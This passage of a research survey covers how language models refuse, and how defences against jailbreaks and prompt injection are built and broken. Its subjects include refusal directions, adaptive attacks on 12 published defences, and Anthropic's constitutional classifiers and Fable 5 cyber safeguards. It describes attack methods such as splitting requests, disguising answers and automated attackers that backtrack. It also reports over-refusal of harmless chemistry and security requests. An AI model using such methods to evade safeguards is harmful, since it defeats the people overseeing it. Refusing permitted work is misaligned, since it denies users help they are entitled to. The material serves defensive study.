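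Later studies found that refusal has a more complex geometry than the single direction originally described. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) identifies distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including declining for safety reasons and declining because the model lacks an ability. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so the original account was close to right about the behaviour.

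Arditi and colleagues also left open whether their direction represented refusal or a concept such as danger. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

### When reasoning models decide

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the chain of thought a reasoning model writes before its answer affects its decision to refuse. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more closely than answers from different chains, which would not happen if the models had decided whether to refuse before they began to reason.

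For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the outcome emerged more gradually. Removing the refusal direction worked less reliably on these models than on older chat models, and typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

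*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's written reasoning protects its refusals. In the same DeepSeek model, changing the activations reversed 39% of refusals when the researchers kept the original reasoning and 70% when they deleted it. When the model wrote new reasoning under the altered activations, 94% of refusals reversed. With that new reasoning in place, 48% of the effect remained after the researchers stopped altering the activations. Written reasoning therefore makes refusals harder to remove by changing activations, but attackers can also target the reasoning itself.

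Ri, Panigrahi and Arora were more sceptical in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026). They trained a probe on four open-weight models' activations at the first token of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, repeated continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. The reasoning sometimes appeared to reverse a decision, but 71% to 92% of those reversals had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

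These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues traced the decision one sentence at a time, and only on prompts whose outcome depended on the reasoning. Ri and colleagues pooled their prompts, many of which may have been clear enough to need no deliberation. Switching reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, so reasoning seems to decide a minority of cases. Switching it on also never reduced harmful compliance and over-refusal at the same time.

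An early decision to refuse also does not always last. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models whose internal refusal signal stays strong through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply just before the answer. All this work used open-weight models, and the largest that Yamaguchi's and Ri's groups tested had about 20 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may behave differently.

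### Twelve published defences against adaptive attackers

By 2025 researchers had published many defences with attack success rates near zero. Most of these researchers had tested their defences on fixed collections of attacks or with generic attack programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attackers tried an input, observed the result and used it to improve the next attempt.

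| Defence | How it works | Attack success in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
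| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

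MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark, and Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1%. The defences blocked the known attacks but were not much harder to break with other attacks.

These are worst-case rates. The attackers had ample computing power and many attempts, and when attacking the classifiers, they could see a confidence score that a real product would usually hide. The percentages are a poor guide to a casual user's chance on a single try. Nasr and colleagues tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and tested the other ten defences against prompt injection. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against fixed tests than against any company's jailbreak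 safeguards.

People did better than the programs. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively in all of them. Hundreds of people had more chances to find an unusual approach than one search program, but the result still shows that a defence can pass an automated test and fail against human attackers. Nasr and colleagues concluded that an automated test can show only that a serious attempt to break a defence failed, not that the defence is robust.

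### Training deeper and training on attacks

Qi and colleagues tried to correct shallow training with 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. After further training on these examples, the Llama model continued a 40-token harmful opening in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. Repeated sampling with varied settings succeeded in 11.3% of cases, down from 54.9%, and optimised strings succeeded in 18.4%, down from 36.5%. The model lost little general usefulness, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. However, deliberate retraining could still remove the refusals.

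Training methods have since extended the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. It also made the model better at resisting supplied openings. *Fail-Closed Alignment* addresses the refusal direction instead. Its method repeatedly finds a refusal direction, disables it along with the earlier ones and retrains the model, which forces the model to learn several independent ways to refuse. The jailbreaks tested in the paper couldn't suppress all of these at once.

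Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign show the weakness of training on a prepared set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in research on image classifiers, meaningful robustness came only from adversarial training that generates new attacks against the current model as training proceeds. Even this training protects only against the kinds of attack it can generate. Adversarial training may still combine well with reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, for example because they had trained on attacks.

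### Deliberative alignment

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to make models reason about safety rules before they answer. OpenAI used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The company first gives a model a request with the relevant written policy and records its reasoning and answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the policy.

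The method addresses mismatched generalisation, because a model that works out what an unusual request means can apply the policy to its meaning. Some evidence suggests that more reasoning helps. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer under attack. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without any adversarial training for the tasks, but there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open-weight models. However, when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Both experiments varied the amount of reasoning, so neither isolates the effect of training on a policy.

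GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with deliberative alignment, complied with 26.5% of the difficult harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used, while the other three models complied with 47.3% to 86.9%. But it also refused 44.9% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. The models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to deliberative alignment alone. With reasoning switched on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both kinds of prompt, which suggests that reasoning made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

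They then tested nine other defences on the four models. Three inserted safety reminders or checks while the model reasoned, and six used further training. None of the 36 combinations of defence and model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Some of the trade-offs may still have been worthwhile. A method called RAPO raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmful prompts from 13.1% to 65.3%, and of harmless ones from 6.0% to 35.0%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 to 30 points, so the model may have learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones somewhat better. After the same method was applied to GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused 67.5% of harmless prompts but only 56.0% of harmful ones.

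### Safe completions in place of flat refusals

Deliberative alignment still taught models to choose between complying and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed that this choice can be fragile. They asked o3 for the same technical information about setting off pyrotechnics in two different wordings. It answered the neutral version in full and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one. The model had judged the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise, instead of the danger of the answer.

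OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, trains the model to give as much help as the policy allows. It can answer fully, give only general information, or refuse with a reason and a safer suggestion. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little because h is low. The formula still leaves some room to trade safety for helpfulness. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would score 0.60, while a more detailed answer with a minor violation, at h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, would score 0.63. Whether the formula favours the more detailed answer depends largely on how harshly the safety grader marks minor violations.

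Yuan and colleagues compared a model given safe-completion training with one that differed only in that part of its training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. The remaining failures were less severe, and the model was more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

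The prompts came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how the method performs against an attacker who adapts to it. Partial answers can also leak practical detail, as Claude Fable 5.1's answers about drugs did. Someone could also collect harmless-looking pieces over several requests.

### Why developers added defences outside the model

A model trained to refuse harmful requests uses the same network to follow users' instructions, including those an attacker writes. A separate classifier only judges whether a request or answer is harmful, so appeals to helpfulness are less likely to sway it. If it checks the answer, it can block harmful content however the request was disguised. Developers can also make a classifier stricter on one subject, such as biological weapons, without retraining the model to refuse more.

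The research on activations also supports using probes, such as Anthropic's for cybersecurity. If a model still represents a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal, a probe can detect this and trigger a block.

But in the retest, attackers also broke all four classifiers tested and got past combinations of defences. Suppose refusals and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same attacks defeat both, 10% do. An adaptive attacker searches for attacks that defeat both. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a filter less capable than the model would miss anything only the model could decode. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers a useful but limited part of a defence, since classifiers are easy to deploy and stop less sophisticated attackers. Developers therefore combine them with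 account checks and monitoring, as Anthropic does with its constitutional classifiers.

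## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check a user's request and the model's answer, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version. Anthropic began using the method in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. A design that uses less compute followed in January 2026.

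The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly all of an attacker's questions. An amateur trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong. A method that worked on only some of those questions would be much less useful to them.

### How Anthropic built the first version

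Anthropic starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content that is separate from the constitution used to train Claude itself. In the published example, on chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted topics include school chemistry and the safe storage of household chemicals. The permitted list also contains crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, so that the classifier learns to leave them to other safeguards.

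A helpful-only model then writes requests on the topics in both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software translates and rephrases the examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The permitted list matters for security as well as convenience, because including examples generated from it improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. The classifier could probably separate the two kinds of content better, and so catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

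Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data. The input classifier is a language model that judges the whole prompt. It also blocks attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, whatever the subject. After each token of the model's answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it instead of waiting for a check of the complete text.

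Each training example has only one label, for the answer as a whole. By the later part of training, the output classifier's estimate after T tokens is its highest score so far:

p(T) = max σ(z(t)), over all t ≤ T

Here z(t) is the raw score after token t, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The maximum matches how the system behaves in use, because harmless text later in an answer can't undo a stop. Training begins with the individual scores and shifts gradually to the maximum, because using the maximum from the start can make training unstable.

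An answer can still give something away before the classifier stops it. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, this happened in 117.

### Two versions and two kinds of evidence

Sharma and colleagues tested a strict prototype against people and a more practical version against automated attacks. The prototype covered all four kinds of weapon. Over about two months, 183 active participants tried to make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), which they reported as more than 3,000 hours. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

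Many of the partial successes exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention many of the items on the grader's list. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The practical version used a smaller model and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

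Human testers therefore spent thousands of hours before publication testing an unusable system, and the low refusal rate came from a different system that human attackers had not yet tested at scale. That low rate also depended on the narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved methods to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate on claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

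The classifiers would have affected chemists much more than other users. The chemical weapons version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the mistakes came from using a model too small to interpret advanced chemistry correctly.

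Another comparison separates the effect of the classifiers from that of refusal training. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. The input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even for the helpful-only model because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging the relative strength of the layers than the danger of an unprotected model.

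### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic next invited the public to attack a version that covered chemical weapons, and reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper. From 3 to 10 February, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions in turn. Every participant got past the first question, but nobody got past the eighth during the first five days.

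Four participants then did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially change the method for some other questions. The other two answered every question, but with methods too narrow to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers. But a determined group could spend far longer than a week and would have no reason to report its success.

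The programmer Simon Willison objected to the earlier contest's focus on universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues had already given an argument for that focus in their paper, based on a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Their best red-teamer got full detail on six of the ten questions. If the other four gave partial detail, the average chance of completing a step is

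0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, someone using an unprotected model has a 7.7% chance of success (0.95^50), while someone using the protected one has a chance of about two in a million (0.77^50). Over five steps, protection lowers the chance only from 77% to 27%, which is still dangerously high. The result therefore depends on how many steps someone needs help with. The calculation also treats steps as independent and allows no second tries, although a real person could ask a follow-up question after a failure. Willison's objection is strongest for short tasks and for people who already have most of the skills they need.

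### Reading the request and answer together

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could hide a request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Anthropic credits CAISI and UK AISI with finding universal jailbreaks that used such disguises.

These attacks also made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. An attacker using the second method would get many wrong answers, but the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

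Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise. This design took 50% more computation to run than the first, because a larger model read every answer.

To reduce computation, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges on for a second check. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block exchanges itself. OpenAI had already used a two-stage system, but its first stage checked only whether a conversation was about a sensitive subject such as biology.

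The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations the model has already computed at each token:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe on a medium-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. During training, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. They also give the most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, which keeps it from learning to flag the harmless opening of an exchange that turns harmful later.

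If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a separate classifier caught more attacks than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. This is probably because separate classifiers' judgements overlapped more with each other than with the probe's.

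### The cost and red-team results of the new design

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Classifier cost, relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
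| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Anthropic says the final design uses roughly 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the version in the 2025 paper.

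The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic announced, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new paper's own implementation of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The final design also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Across the three newer designs, they found eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. This is better evidence that reading the exchange as a whole helps. The researchers also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the information they gave participants during testing, so the rates aren't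 strictly comparable.

Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table either. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final test is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because the result depends partly on who did the testing.

### What a false-positive rate of 0.05% means

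The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes correct refusals. Harmful requests are rare, so this figure is close to the false-positive rate. At that rate, the classifiers would wrongly block 50,000 of every 100 million harmless exchanges.

Suppose the same traffic also contains 1,000 harmful exchanges and the system catches 95% of them. The share of blocked exchanges that are really harmful would be

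950 ÷ (950 + 50,000) = 1.9%

About 98 of every 100 blocks would therefore affect someone who had done nothing wrong, even though the system correctly classifies 99.95% of harmless exchanges and 95% of harmful ones. Automatically banning users after a single block would mostly punish innocent people.

A looser threshold reduces the number of wrong blocks but lets more harmful answers through. If it cut wrong blocks from 50,000 to 25,000 but caught 900 harmful exchanges instead of 950, the stricter setting would add 500 wrong blocks for each extra harmful exchange it caught. That tradeoff may be reasonable when the answer could help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, but it would be a poor one for requests about picking locks.

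*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. The system sent blocked requests to a less capable model, so users usually got a weaker answer instead of none. This reduced the harm from each wrong block, but people asking about lab results or school biology still lost access to the model they had chosen.

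In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Better training can reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no detection rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more accurate classification and how much from simply letting more requests through. The classifier continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

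The classifiers also wrongly block people who aren't asking about science. Anthropic warned users of Sonnet 4.5 that encoded data, including the identifiers programmers use to track versions of their code, could set off the classifiers. They check for hidden messages, and an ordinary string of random-looking characters can resemble one.

### Narrow coverage and automated attacks

The classifiers cover only the subjects in their constitutions. When Anthropic introduced them with Opus 4, it said they weren't intended to stop narrow jailbreaks, misuse unrelated to these weapons, or requests for single, commonly available facts. It has since built similar classifiers for cybersecurity, but a low attack success rate on chemical weapons is not evidence of how well a model resists requests for malware or fraud.

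Anthropic doesn't apply the classifiers to every model or customer. In its February 2026 risk report, it listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and several older models as running without them, because it considered those models less able to help with a serious attack. It also exempts some vetted customers, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. Someone who stole an exempt user's credentials could avoid the classifiers, so Anthropic monitors for leaked credentials.

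In February 2026, UK AISI announced that automated search can produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems, including those with constitutional classifiers. Such a search is harder to stop if the defence checks each exchange separately, so UK AISI recommended looking for suspicious patterns across traffic. Anthropic had similarly proposed, after its public challenge, investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

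Detecting repeated attempts makes a long search risky, because the attacker may lose the account before the search succeeds. It also avoids much of the base-rate problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges a month would expect one wrong block every two months, while an attacker might accumulate hundreds of blocks in a day. The difference is less clear in practice, because wrong blocks are concentrated among people such as chemists, and an attacker can divide the work among several accounts. Anthropic would still need to review accounts with many blocks before banning them.

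It is unclear how much of this monitoring Anthropic does. The February risk report says the company had given less priority to offline monitoring, which checks past traffic for signs of jailbreaks, because the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize". It relied more on its real-time classifiers, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and searches of criminal forums. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against the classifiers since May 2025, but it took longer than it had hoped to fix those that testers had found privately.

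## How the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 were tested before launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same network with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers that kept it from working on hacking and most of biology. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

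The reason for the split was the model's skill at hacking. In one test, Anthropic gave the unprotected model a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's usual defences removed, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. The model succeeded in 221 of 250 runs (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable model on general release. UK AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once inside them.

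### Four new classifiers

Fable 5 kept Anthropic's existing classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and added four more. The cybersecurity classifier covers exploits and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to the next. The new biology and chemistry classifier covers far more than the old ones, because Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. The third targets distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model that they could then release without safeguards. The fourth covers work on building frontier AI models. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed it to pass requests to an Opus model, as the others do.

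The cyber system uses the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues described. Anthropic trained the system on harmful exchanges, on versions of them altered to resemble the jailbreaks that most worried the company, and on attacks from its own automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thinks widespread abuse would depend on them.

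In July, Anthropic published a list of what it wants the cyber classifier to block. The top of the list covers ransomware, malware and other uses that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic also wants to block exploit writing and penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission. Security professionals do this work every day, but a classifier can't detect whether they have permission. Lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, sometimes gets through. Debugging and fixing known flaws should pass.

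Like the biology classifier, the cyber classifier has a safety margin, meaning it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Security researchers soon found such requests blocked. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

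Anthropic blocked some routine tasks in Fable 5 as a precaution, which makes jailbreaks harder to count. A forbidden answer may contain working malware, or only help with one of those routine tasks.

### What happens to a blocked request

When one of the new classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 and the user sees a notice. The API returns a refusal with a reason by default, but a business can choose to have another model take over. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the weapons classifiers refused on Sonnet 4.5, because one session can contain many exchanges.

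As with biology questions, the fallback to Opus 4.8 makes false alarms less disruptive for users. But an attacker who sets off the classifier can also still use Opus 4.8, which has its own, weaker cyber safeguards. Anthropic therefore concluded only that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. The notice keeps honest users informed, but it also lets an attacker see immediately which wording failed.

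Part of the evidence for that conclusion comes from ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, so the test shows how often they detect undisguised exploit work but is weak evidence about jailbreaks. A capable model can also do useful work in 27 turns, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the runs had got when they were flagged. It does say that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked requests outright.

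### Thirty days of stored conversations

Some businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic began keeping both for 30 days when these businesses used Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that conversations are stored because some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records every access.

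Many regulated businesses found the data retention rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system is ready. Anthropic also argues there that detecting sophisticated misuse requires stored data. By that reasoning, it cannot detect such misuse at these companies until the system is ready. Large, identified firms are unlikely to carry out attacks themselves, but thieves do steal their credentials.

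### A goal measured in days

Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to be perfectly robust. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Its wider aim was to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that the company could detect and stop it before anyone used it at scale. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks was less hopeful, telling SC Media that such protections slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with the time and money to keep trying.

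Several days of resistance is enough only if Anthropic detects the attacker in that time, and none of its published robustness tests measured how quickly its monitoring would do so. Anthropic also did not define what withstanding an attack means. The definition matters because a safeguard could fail on individual questions within an hour and still prevent a complete cyberattack for a month.

For most of the tests, Anthropic wrote realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting flaws, building ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. The tasks ranged from a few actions to long sessions, and models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. Fable 5 is more capable than either, so if nobody could get it to finish a task, the likely cause was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability.

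The inference is sound when the gap is large. Suppose an unprotected model completes 80% of the tasks and a protected one completes 5%. Lack of ability can explain at most 20 points of the protected model's 95% failure rate. The inference is weaker for a single task, which the model might have failed anyway. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, as Cunningham and colleagues found, so a tester may get past every safeguard and still fail. Such a failure should count in the defence's favour, because a real attacker would face the same problem.

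Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because it can do things that Opus 4.8 can't. The tests used easier tasks, within reach of Opus 4.6, so they don't show whether an attacker could get at those abilities. Harder tasks usually take more steps, which gives the classifiers more chances to react. But a stronger model may also need less explicit instructions, which would make a harmful request easier to disguise. The tests can't show which effect is larger.

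Several testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers within hours, later some steps of longer attacks |
| Gray Swan public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
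| Gray Swan private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two methods | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | No task completed |
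| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

### The automated attacker

Anthropic built its automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker tries to steer the target model through one of the shorter tasks. If a classifier blocks it, the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, and it can split the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under their default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

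This is the card's best evidence that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones, because the attacker and its turn limit were the same for each model. The absolute figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the tasks as mostly simple, "sometimes as simple as encrypting files on a remote server", and doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness. Some of those successes may have been within the safety margin.

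For other attackers, though, 5% may be too low. Anthropic developed this program as part of its work on the classifiers, which it had trained on attacks from its internal red-teaming programs, so an attacker with different habits might do better. The figure also appears to count only Fable 5's own help. In the apps, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the same program completed more than half of the tasks with that model. Anthropic revised the tasks for later models and began running the whole test eight times per model, which makes the newer results more precise.

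### The Gray Swan bounties

Gray Swan ran a public and a private competition that paid people for jailbreaks. In the public competition, participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by Fable 5's cyber classifier. They could write the system prompt, send several prompts in a session and use other AI models, as long as Opus 4.8 did the essential reasoning.

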